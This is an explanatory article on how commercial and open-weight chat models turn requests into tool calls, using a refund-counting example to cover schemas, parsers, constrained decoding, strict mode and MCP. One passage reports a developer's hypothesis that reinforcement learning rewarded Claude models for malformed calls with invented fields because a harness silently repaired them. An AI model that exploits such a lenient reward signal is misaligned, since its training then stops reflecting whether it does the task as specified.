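# Function calling in commercial chat models: how requests become tool calls, and how reliable they are

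## What function calling is

Function calling lets a commercial chat model respond to a request made in ordinary language by writing a structured instruction, which other software then runs. The instruction names a function (a small program that does one job) and gives its arguments, the values the function needs, such as a date or a country code. Developers use function calling to connect chat models to databases, calendars, payment systems and search engines. OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all offer it, sometimes under the name "tool calling" or "tool use". Most people use the names interchangeably, but Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, prefers "tool calling" as the more general term because vendors now also supply ready-made tools such as code interpreters.

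A chat model by itself only continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 150,000 words. The text the model learned from doesn't include a company's refund records, and what the model writes has no effect outside the conversation until another program acts on it. That program, the application, sends the model requests, runs the calls it writes and returns the results. Some writers call it the harness.

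Suppose that on 6 December 2026 someone at an online shop types, "How many refunds did we give German customers last quarter?" The answer is in the shop's database. The shop's developers have written a function, `count_refunds`, which takes a country, a start date, an end date and a status, and returns a number.

### The refund question in five steps

OpenAI's developer guide divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives an answer.

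In the first step the application sends the user's question together with a tool definition for each function on offer. The definition is the name, description and argument schema by which the model knows the tool. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which arguments exist, what type each one has and which values it may take. Vendors write it in JSON Schema, a standard built on JSON, which is a plain-text format that sets out data as pairs of names and values inside braces. For the refund function the definition could look like this:

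```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "count_refunds",
  "description": "Counts refunds to customers in one country. The dates refer to the day a refund reached the given status.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "country": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Two-letter code of the customer's country, e.g. FR"
      },
      "start_date": {
        "type": "string",
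        "description": "First day to count, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "end_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Last day to count, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "status": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["requested", "paid"],
        "description": "Whether the customer has asked for the refund or received it"
      }
    },
    "required": ["country", "start_date", "end_date", "status"],
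    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `enum` line limits `status` to two values, `required` makes all four arguments compulsory, and the last setting forbids any other arguments. But `country` accepts any string, so "Germany" satisfies the schema even though the model is supposed to write a two-letter code. That instruction appears only in the description.

Descriptions matter for another reason. The model receives the definition and, later, the result; it never receives the code of the function. Whether `count_refunds` dates a refund by the day the customer asked or by the day the money went out is invisible to the model unless somebody has written it down. The same goes for today's date, without which "last quarter" has no meaning. The application usually has to supply it: when OpenAI added periodic reminders of the current time to its Agents API in October 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog*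 listed them as experimental and off by default. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

In the second step the model replies with a call instead of a sentence:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "count_refunds",
  "arguments": {
    "country": "DE",
    "start_date": "2026-07-01",
    "end_date": "2026-09-30",
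    "status": "paid"
  }
}
```

(OpenAI in fact delivers the arguments as a JSON string, which the application has to parse.) This is the correct call for the question. People who build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, write down the call they consider correct for each request, known as the reference call, and score models against it.

Even in this simple case, the reference call depends on reading "last quarter" as the last full calendar quarter, "German customers" as customers in Germany, and "give" as meaning that the money went out. For a shop whose financial year starts in February, "last quarter" would mean August to October, so the same request would need a different reference call.

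In the third step, the application reads the function's name, extracts the arguments and runs `count_refunds` against the database. If the function returns 412, the application sends that number back in the fourth step under the same `call_id`, along with the original question, the tool definition and the model's call. In the fifth step, the model writes something like "We paid 412 refunds to German customers between July and September."

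The model may also write another call at that point, and the cycle repeats. A single reply can contain no calls, one call or several, and OpenAI advises developers to write code that assumes several. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also let GPT-6 Astra continue working while the application runs a function, so the steps can overlap, but the model still sends each call to the application, which returns the result.

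Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own", and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* likewise makes the developer responsible for running the function. Vendors' announcements have been less precise. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the feature said the model would choose a tool and "execute an action on their behalf", which describes what a user sees rather than how it works. For some tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees the call only after it has run, but the model still only writes the request and a separate program carries it out.

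This division lets the application inspect a call to a tool like `count_refunds` before running it. The application can correct the call, ask a person to approve it, or refuse it, and a wrong call does no harm until it is run.

### Where the feature came from

Turning sentences into something a machine can execute is a much older project than the chat model. Researchers in semantic parsing, a field whose name dates from the 1970s, built systems that translated a sentence into a logical form: an expression in a formal language that states the meaning of the sentence exactly enough for a machine to evaluate it. A query in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases, is a logical form. For the refund question it might read:

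```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds
WHERE country = 'DE' AND status = 'paid'
AND paid_on BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
```

Early semantic parsers relied on handwritten grammars. Later ones learned from sentences paired with logical forms, such as questions about flights with the matching SQL. Voice assistants used a narrower method, sorting each utterance into one of a fixed set of intents and then filling in that intent's slots, such as a departure city and a destination.

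A call to `count_refunds` closely resembles slot filling, with one intent and four slots. It also has the same limits. The request "refunds in every country where sales fell last quarter" does not fit into the four arguments, and to answer it in one call the model would have to write a full query. Function calling allows this too, because an argument can itself be SQL. Chat models mainly made it easier to add a new subject, which takes a tool definition in the request instead of the new rules or training examples that a traditional parser needed.

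Two research projects came shortly before the commercial feature. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a large language model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions and their results. To answer factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. On a test of checking factual claims, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without lookup. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of wrong answers to those questions, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without lookup and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same step.

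ReAct left the model unchanged and relied entirely on examples in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to write calls. They had GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, insert possible calls into ordinary web text, for instance a calculator call just before a percentage. They ran every call and kept only those that reduced the model's error in predicting the following tokens by at least a threshold τ, so that L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. Here L⁺ is the error when the model has seen the call and its result, and L⁻ is the smaller of the error with no call and the error with a call but no result. They then trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls in place.

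When the trained model wrote the symbol that comes before a result, the surrounding software paused generation, ran the call, inserted the response and let the model continue. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. The training involved no user, though. A call counted as good if it made the next words of a web page easier to predict, whether or not it would have served a user's request.

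OpenAI introduced function calling as a commercial feature on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to detect when a request needs a function and to reply with JSON that fits the function's definition. The intended uses included business questions. One of OpenAI's examples turned "Who are my top ten customers this month?" into a call with a start date, an end date and a limit. Another turned a question about one customer's orders last month into an SQL query. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

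OpenAI's original request format had a parameter called `functions`. OpenAI deprecated it in favour of `tools` on 6 November 2023, so documentation from different years uses different words for the same thing. In OpenAI's current usage, a function is a tool defined by a JSON schema, while a "custom tool" accepts free text.

Other vendors followed within months. Anthropic added tool use to Claude 2.1 as a beta feature on 21 November 2023. Google opened Gemini Pro to developers on 13 December, and *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Banks and Gokturk, 2023) listed function calling among its features. Mistral AI added it in February 2024, and *Mistral Large* (Willison, 2024) described its version as "clearly based on OpenAI's own function design". By the end of May 2024, tool use had left beta for the whole Claude 3 family. The exchange is the same across vendors,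 though their formats differ in detail: a call is a `function_call` at OpenAI and a `tool_use` block at Anthropic.

### Three questions about any call

People who say that function calling "works" may mean three different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A well-formed call is valid JSON and fits the schema. According to OpenAI's help pages, its JSON mode ensures, with some exceptions, that the output parses, but does not guarantee that it matches any particular schema. In the refund example, a call with the status "refunded" would be valid JSON but would not fit the schema, which permits only "requested" and "paid".

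A schema-valid error is a call that satisfies the schema but doesn't match what the user meant. For example, if the user wants to count the refunds the shop gave and the model writes "requested" instead of "paid", the call counts the refunds customers asked for.

A correct call can still produce a wrong result. For example, the model may write exactly the reference call and get a number that is too low because the database failed to load the last week of September and reported no error.

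A short program can check whether a call is well formed by comparing it with the schema, and strict mode, a vendor setting that blocks output outside the schema, can prevent most malformed calls. Judging whether the call matches the user's meaning requires knowing what the user meant, which the schema doesn't record, and judging the result requires knowing the state of the data.

A correct number also doesn't prove that the call was correct. If the shop received 412 refund requests and paid out 412 refunds in the same quarter, the call with "requested" would return the right figure even though it counted requests instead of paid refunds. A reviewer who looked only at the figure would approve a call that will probably return the wrong one the next time someone asks.

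## How tool definitions reach the model and how a call is written

The application exchanges JSON objects with the vendor, but the model handles only tokens. The vendor's software turns the tool list into text before the model runs, then turns the model's text back into an object. A fault in either conversion can lose a call that the model is able to write.

### From tool list to prompt

OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, the instructions that come before the user's words, "in a syntax the model has been trained on". OpenAI's guide doesn't show this syntax. The definitions take up part of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens.

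Anthropic publishes more. When a request contains tools, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API builds a special system prompt. For the refund question it would run, in outline:

1. a sentence telling the model that it has tools for answering the user's question
2. instructions on how to format a call, which Anthropic leaves out of the published version
3. rules for writing values: plain text as it stands, lists and objects as JSON
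4. the definition of `count_refunds`, in JSON Schema
5. the developer's own system prompt, for example "Today is 6 December 2026"
6. the tool configuration

The schema is only text inside that prompt, so the line that limits `status` to two values is no more binding than a sentence in the description. Only training leads the model to follow it, unless the vendor also uses constrained decoding to block tokens that would break the schema.

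For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the whole conversion is public. The developer usually supplies a chat template, a script that combines the system message, tool definitions and earlier turns into a single text. Reserved control tokens mark where each part begins and ends. vLLM, an open-source program for running these models, applies the template. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists a recommended setup for each model family, and sometimes recommends an altered template because the original fails. For example, one of Mistral's templates requires call IDs of exactly nine digits, but vLLM generates longer ones.

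Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, replaces the template with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM's version of that program treats anything that users and tools supply as ordinary content. A customer who typed the characters of a control token into a refund form would therefore not accidentally open a tool call.

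### From marked text to a call object

The source code of vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 documents how that model writes a call. Here is the refund call in that format, with a description in square brackets in place of each marker:

```
[tools section opens]
  [call opens: tool "count_refunds", index 1]
    [argument opens: key "country", type string] DE [argument closes]
    [argument opens: key "start_date", type string] 2026-07-01 [argument closes]
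    [argument opens: key "end_date", type string] 2026-09-30 [argument closes]
    [argument opens: key "status", type string] paid [argument closes]
  [call closes]
[tools section closes]
```

The parser, a small program that runs on the model's output, looks for the marker that opens the tools section. It takes the function's name from the call marker, then reads each argument in turn, keeping strings as they are and decoding numbers, lists and other types from JSON. Finally, it combines the name and arguments into the object that the application receives.

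Other models write the same call quite differently. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format named Harmony, and OpenAI warns that they won't work correctly without it. As vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.tool_parsers.harmony_tool_parser* shows, a Harmony call addresses a message to a function and puts all the arguments in one JSON object. Some Llama models write a line of Python:

```python
[count_refunds(country='DE', start_date='2026-07-01', end_date='2026-09-30', status='paid')]
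```

Llama 3.2 puts no special token before or after that line, so the parser has to recognise a call from its syntax. Whoever runs the model selects the parser when starting vLLM, and a parser built for one of these formats will usually fail to detect calls written in another.

With commercial models, the vendor runs both conversions on its own servers. OpenAI's function-calling guide doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra uses Harmony, and Anthropic doesn't publish its formatting instructions. If an expected call doesn't arrive, a developer can't tell from the reply whether the model didn't write one or the parser couldn't read it.

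### How calls get lost

A developer can find out with an open model. vLLM's post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on a test of about 4,000 requests. Through Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 calls, all of which fit their schemas. When the downloadable version ran on vLLM, only 248 replies ended in a call, and only 218 of those calls were valid.

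Two of the faults were in the prompt. The chat template needed an option that adds the marker opening the model's turn, but for security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template's code declares by name. The template didn't declare this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering it. The other fault affected conversations in which an earlier turn contained a call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

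A third fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 gives each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and the parser took the function's name from the part after the full stop. When the model wrote `search:2` instead, the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's engineers traced such IDs to the conversation history. If earlier calls came from another system with a different ID style, the model tended to imitate it. Moonshot's API avoids the problem by rewriting old IDs before passing them to the model.

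After the fixes, vLLM returned about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 others still failed validation. Some of these named a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this error with constrained decoding. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the software around them. An open model's published score is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a host that uses a different template or parser. Moonshot now tests other hosts for this reason, and its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists checks on whether a host's calls come at the right moments and fit their schemas.

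Tool calls can also be lost when the model reaches its length limit. vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 accepts a call only once its closing marker has arrived. If the model reaches the limit partway through its only call, the parser drops that call and reports that the model called no tool. If a user asks for German and French refunds and the limit falls in the middle of the second call, the parser returns only the German call. Applications should check the reply's finish reason, the field that records why generation stopped, before treating a missing call as the model's decision.

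An application can also stream a reply, receiving it in pieces while the model is still writing. OpenAI first sends the function's name, then fragments of the arguments, then the complete call. Code that reads the arguments too early may find an incomplete value, such as `"end_date": "2026-09-3`. vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 holds each call back until it is complete, which is safer but shows the user nothing in the meantime. The parser also uses separate code for streamed and whole replies. In a whole reply, it stops looking for calls at the end of the tools section, but in a streamed reply it continues past that point. A stray call after the tools section would therefore reach the application only if the reply were streamed.

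Sometimes the markers reach the application unparsed. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building such applications, describes this happening with questions that needed about five or more calls. The early calls parsed correctly, but then a raw call came back as plain text, and the application treated it as the final answer and stopped.

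### How models learn to write calls

Toolformer's training favoured calls that made web text easier to predict. Developers train current chat models on whole conversations with tools, usually in two stages. The first, fine-tuning, is further training on examples that each contain a tool list, a request, the calls in the model's own marked format and the results. The model learns to predict the tokens of the calls. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

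The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI (2025) describe both stages in their technical report *Kimi K2*. They collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. They then created agents with different sets of these tools, and tasks with written criteria for success. Language models played the users, and a simulator played the tools, tracking the effects of each call and sometimes returning failures. A judge model compared each finished conversation with the criteria, and only the successful ones became training examples. For programming tasks, the team ran real code in isolated environments instead. In the reinforcement-learning stage, they scored some tasks with checks that have definite answers, such as software tests, and had the model itself judge others against written criteria.

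*Born To Be Agentic*, an article on the release of Kimi K2, reports that the model came second among those compared on AceBench, a tool-use benchmark, with 76.5% against 80.1% for GPT-4.1. That is a good result for an open model, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the simulated conversations rather than the rest of the training. Simulated tools can also teach a model to fill in a date argument, but not that a particular shop dates its refunds by the day of payment.

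OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe this training in their tool documentation. Developers can train a model further by fine-tuning it, which OpenAI suggests for large sets of functions or difficult tasks. Google built FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model that can run on a phone, for developers to fine-tune on their own functions.

### Settings that limit the model's choice

By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. The `tool_choice` setting changes that, and its values differ slightly between vendors. The last column shows what vLLM guarantees for open models.

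| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Do the arguments fit the schema in vLLM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` | Guaranteed only with strict mode |
| At least one call | `required` | `any` | Guaranteed |
| One particular function | the function's name | `tool` plus the name | Guaranteed |
| No calls | `none` | `none` | No calls to check |

Even when vLLM guarantees the form of a call, it guarantees only one that software can parse, "not a high-quality one". If the application requires a call and the user types "Thanks, that's all", the model still has to write one, and it will give `count_refunds` a country and dates that the user didn't ask for. Requiring a call is suitable when it is already clear that one is needed, such as when a user clicks a "count refunds" button on a form.

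When a request forces a tool call, Anthropic's API writes the start of the reply itself, so the model begins inside the call and can't reason or explain anything first. Opus 5 accepts forced calls, but several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject them with an error. For those models, Anthropic recommends using `auto` with strict mode and asking for the tool in the prompt.

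The value `none` doesn't necessarily shorten the prompt; vLLM, for example, leaves the definitions in it unless the operator sets a separate option. OpenAI also offers a list of allowed tools, which limits the model to some of the tools in the request without changing the full list. The start of the prompt then stays the same between requests, so OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of that text and charge less for it. The shop could send `count_refunds` and `issue_refund` every time but allow only the first while staff are reading reports.

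When a user asks about refunds in Germany and France, the model can write both calls in one reply. Anthropic's models have done this by default since Claude 4. The calls have to be independent, because the model writes the second before it sees the result of the first. A request for refunds in the country with the most sales needs two rounds, because the model has to identify the country before it can look up the refunds. Developers can limit a reply to one call with `parallel_tool_calls: false` at OpenAI or `disable_parallel_tool_use: true` at Anthropic.

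Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* says applications should return all the results of parallel calls in one message. Sending them in separate messages makes Claude less likely to write parallel calls later in the conversation. As with Kimi K2's call IDs, the model follows patterns in the conversation history in its prompt, including the application's mistakes.

### The Model Context Protocol

So far the shop's developers have written the definition of `count_refunds` into their own application. If the company also wants to use the function from Claude, a coding assistant and a customer-service program, each needs its own copy of the definition. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets the function's owner publish the definition once, on a server that any compatible application can query. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits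 over 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification page (2026) defines two main requests. The application uses `tools/list` to ask the server for its tool definitions, then copies them into the tool list it sends to the model, where they become prompt text as described above. When the model writes a call, the application uses `tools/call` to pass the tool's name and arguments to the server. Because the application handles both requests, the model does not need to support MCP itself.

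An application can't always copy a tool definition from an MCP server unchanged. MCP allows full stops in a tool's name but Anthropic's API doesn't, so it has to rename a tool such as `refunds.count` before offering it to Claude. If two servers both publish a tool named `search`, the MCP specification recommends adding a prefix to tell them apart. Copying a definition also puts text written by the server's owner into another company's prompt. Under the specification, applications must not trust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they trust the server.

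The version of 28 July 2026 lets tool definitions express more. The previous version, from November 2025, made the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema the default. The new one allows that edition's full vocabulary, including alternatives, conditions and reusable parts, according to the release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The arguments as a whole must still form an object. The shop could now let `count_refunds` accept either two dates or the name of a quarter, but not both. Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* gives a banking example, in which any transfer above $10,000 must include an approval code. An older definition could state that rule only in a description, where software couldn't check it. JSON Schema still has no keyword for comparing two arguments, so it can't require the start date to come before the end date.

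The new version also loosens the rules for result schemas. A server can declare that `count_refunds` returns a plain whole number, such as 412, which earlier versions required to be wrapped in an object. Because a complicated schema can overload the software that checks it, the protocol calls for developers to limit schema depth and validation time. It also forbids software from automatically fetching parts of a schema from outside addresses.

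MCP permits tool definitions that a model's vendor may not fully support. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, supports only part of JSON Schema. If a developer omits the strict setting, OpenAI's Responses API tries to adapt the schema to strict mode. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort calling and returns the tool marked `strict: false`. Adding a conditional rule to a definition can therefore remove the guarantee that the other arguments match the schema.

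## Forcing calls to fit a schema

Training makes a model likely to follow a schema but doesn't guarantee it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas followed them in 93% of OpenAI's tests, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from June 2023. When OpenAI added constrained decoding, GPT-4o's rate rose to 100%.

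### How constrained decoding works

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are valid.
2. As the model writes, the software tracks the grammar state, which is its current position in those rules.
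3. The state determines which tokens may come next. After `"status": "`, only tokens that begin "requested" or "paid" are valid.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, updates the state and returns to step 3.

If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

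P′(t) = P(t) / Z for every t in A, and P′(t) = 0 for every other token,

where Z is the sum of P over the tokens in A. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the same formula in fuller notation.

OpenAI compiles schemas to context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. Some other systems use finite-state machines, which are simpler but generally can't handle a schema that refers to itself. In 2024, OpenAI said compiling took under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. The vendors store the result, so only the first request with a new schema has this delay.

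Now suppose the model is writing the refund call and has reached `status`. For simplicity, treat each possible status as one token.

| Status | Model's probability | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.7 | 0 |
| requested | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 |
| paid | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 |

The schema doesn't allow "approved", so the software removes it and divides the other two probabilities by 0.3. The most likely outcome is a valid call that counts refund requests, but the user asked about refunds the shop gave.

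Without the constraint, the model would have written "approved" 70% of the time. A schema check would have rejected that value, and the application could have sent back the two permitted values and let the model try again. The constraint raises the chance of the right status from 10% to 33%, but also raises the chance of a wrong status that passes the schema check from 20% to 67%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the constrained call will have the wrong status every time.

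The rise in the chance of the right answer is general. Nguyen and colleagues show that the probability of a complete correct answer becomes

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

with one Z for each token along the way. No Z is greater than 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, and that the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same.

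Wrong answers can gain more probability. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls the method myopic, because it checks each token without accounting for where the remaining choices lead. Suppose the schema allows only "requested" and "paid in full", and the model gives "requested" a probability of 0.4 and "paid" a probability of 0.6, but would almost always follow "paid" with "in part". The word "paid" is a valid beginning, so it keeps its 0.6. The software then blocks "part", and the model has to finish with "full". The call contains "paid in full" 60% of the time, though the model would almost never have written that without the constraint.

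### What strict mode guarantees

OpenAI and Anthropic both apply this method to tool calls when a developer sets `strict: true` in the tool definition. Anthropic's version came later, as a public beta in November 2025, and *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) dates its general release to February 2026. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the call names one of the available tools. OpenAI promises that calls will "reliably adhere" to the schema and recommends always turning the setting on. The setting is off by default in OpenAI's older Chat Completions API.

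The table shows which parts of JSON Schema each vendor supports, according to OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments not listed in the schema | The schema must forbid them | The schema must forbid them |
| Optional arguments | None, but an argument may accept null | Up to 24 per request |
| Number ranges | Yes | No |
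| Text patterns | Yes | Simple ones |
| List lengths | Minimum and maximum | A minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No |
| Some limits on size | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools per request |

OpenAI's fine-tuned models don't support schema rules for number ranges, text patterns or list lengths. Anthropic's API returns an error if a strict schema contains a feature it doesn't support. Most of Anthropic's software kits avoid the error by moving the unsupported rule into the argument's description. If the shop limited a refund to 500 euros, Claude would then receive the limit only as guidance, and enforcing it would require a check after generation, which some of the kits perform.

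Strict mode enforces only the rules in the schema, so it would accept "Germany" as the country in `count_refunds`. A pattern requiring two capital letters would block that, but it would still accept "GE", the code for Georgia, when the correct code is "DE". Allowing only the codes of countries where the shop sells would block "GE" too, unless the shop sells in Georgia.

### The case of the invented fields

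*Better Models*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), describes a failure that strict mode is well suited to prevent. Pi, a coding assistant, has a file-editing tool that takes a file path and a list of edits, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. In July 2026 Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that the schema doesn't contain, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `oldText2`. Pi rejected those calls and asked the model to try again. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte. The older Claude models didn't show the problem.

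A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the failure. Ronacher could reproduce it only with conversations recorded by another user, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When Ronacher continued one of those sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks (the model's recorded reasoning) from the history halved the failure rate. With strict mode on, the failures stopped in Ronacher's runs.

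Ronacher hypothesizes that the problem comes from training. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a flatter edit tool with no nested list. Its code also repairs malformed calls, for example by accepting alternative argument names and dropping unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models with reinforcement learning in Claude Code or something similar, a call with an extra field still completes the task and earns the reward, so training doesn't discourage extra fields. The models would also become specialized to the format of Claude Code's tool and do worse with a tool like Pi's.

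That would explain why the newer models did worse, but Anthropic doesn't publish the training details that could confirm it. The evidence comes from one developer and one tool. The 20% comes from a single session, which Ronacher picked because it showed the fault, so it isn't an estimate of how often Claude's calls fail in general. The evidence does show that a newer model can be worse at a particular schema, so developers should retest their tools when they change models.

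### Do strict calls still need checking?

Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the benefits of strict mode, but its documentation describes several situations in which an application still has to check a call and sometimes retry it. Ronacher's case supports Anthropic's claim for invented fields.

Anthropic advises retrying with a higher limit when a call is cut off at the token limit. The model may also refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema. A refusal has the same success code as an ordinary reply, so the application has to check the stop reason to detect it. OpenAI also makes exceptions for cut-off calls and refusals.

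Even when a schema lists the permitted values, Claude may return one with different capitalisation, usually in the first letter of a word after a space, and the API reports no error. If the shop's database stored the status "Paid out" and Claude wrote "Paid Out", a case-sensitive search would find no refunds, and the user would see a plausible but wrong answer of zero. Anthropic tells developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

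OpenAI has its own exception for fine-tuned models, turning strict mode off for their calls when they write several in one turn. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own tools could therefore have the schema guarantee when a user asks about Germany but lose it when the user asks about Germany and France together, if the model writes a separate call for each country. At launch in 2024, strict mode didn't work with parallel calls from any model.

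A call that fits its schema can still contain the wrong values. OpenAI warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model may make up values when the user's input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fill the schema in. Most failed calls already fit their schemas, so strict mode can't prevent them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested schema constraints on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares calls with reference calls. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls every time, and adding a schema constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

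Anthropic's statement is therefore too broad. With strict mode on, an application can stop checking for missing arguments, extra arguments and wrong types in calls that finished normally, but it still has to validate everything else before it runs a call. OpenAI's promise is narrower and covers only "incorrectly formatted responses".

### Grammars for free-text tools

Some tools take text that would be awkward to wrap in JSON, such as a database query or a line of code. For these, a developer can use one of OpenAI's custom tools with a grammar for the text. The grammar can be a regular expression, which describes a text pattern, or a context-free grammar written in Lark notation. OpenAI then applies the same masking as in strict mode, using the open-source program LLGuidance.

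A Lark grammar for the refund query might look like this:

```
start: "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds WHERE country = '" COUNTRY "' AND status = '" STATUS "' AND paid_on BETWEEN '" DATE "' AND '" DATE "'"
COUNTRY: /[A-Z]{2}/
STATUS: "requested" | "paid"
DATE: /[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}/
```

This grammar prevents the model from writing a command that deletes refunds or reads another table, but the model can still write a date such as 2026-99-99 or combine the status "requested" with a range of payment dates.

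A grammar can also contradict the tool's description. In one of OpenAI's examples, a timestamp tool's description mentions the 24-hour format, but its grammar accepts only times with AM or PM. The grammar takes priority, so a model that followed the description and began to write "14:00" would have to switch to the AM/PM format partway through.

OpenAI advises developers to keep grammars simple, and its API may reject complex ones. It also warns that a model under an unfamiliar grammar can drift into long or repetitive output that is valid but wrong. To reduce drift, it suggests tightening the grammar, adding examples to the prompt and having the model reason more before the call. Lee and colleagues found a severe case of valid but useless output on a set of competition maths problems. GPT-5.4 nano's score fell by 59.4 percentage points when a Lark grammar forced its answers into XML, a format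 that marks each part of a text with tags, but by only 2.7 points with the same prompts and no grammar. Under the grammar, the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would use algebra, instead of solving the problem. A JSON constraint did not cause a similar drop, and the older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML grammar, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

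### Does a fixed format make a model less accurate?

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a format also makes the content of a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues, started the dispute by reporting that requiring JSON lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by as much as 27.3 percentage points. The company dottxt replied that year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests differed in other ways.

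Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, applied the argument to tool calling. They replaced JSON calls with plain text. The model first thinks about which tools are relevant, then lists every tool with YES or NO, and a simple parser reads the list. They compared this method with each vendor's own tool calling on ten models and two invented assistants, one for a music venue's customers and one for mental health support. Each assistant received 16 messages under an original and a reworded prompt, with five repeats, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected tools.

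Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain text. Open-weight models gained 26.1 percentage points on average and closed ones 10.6. GPT-5 went from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 from about 40% to 90%.

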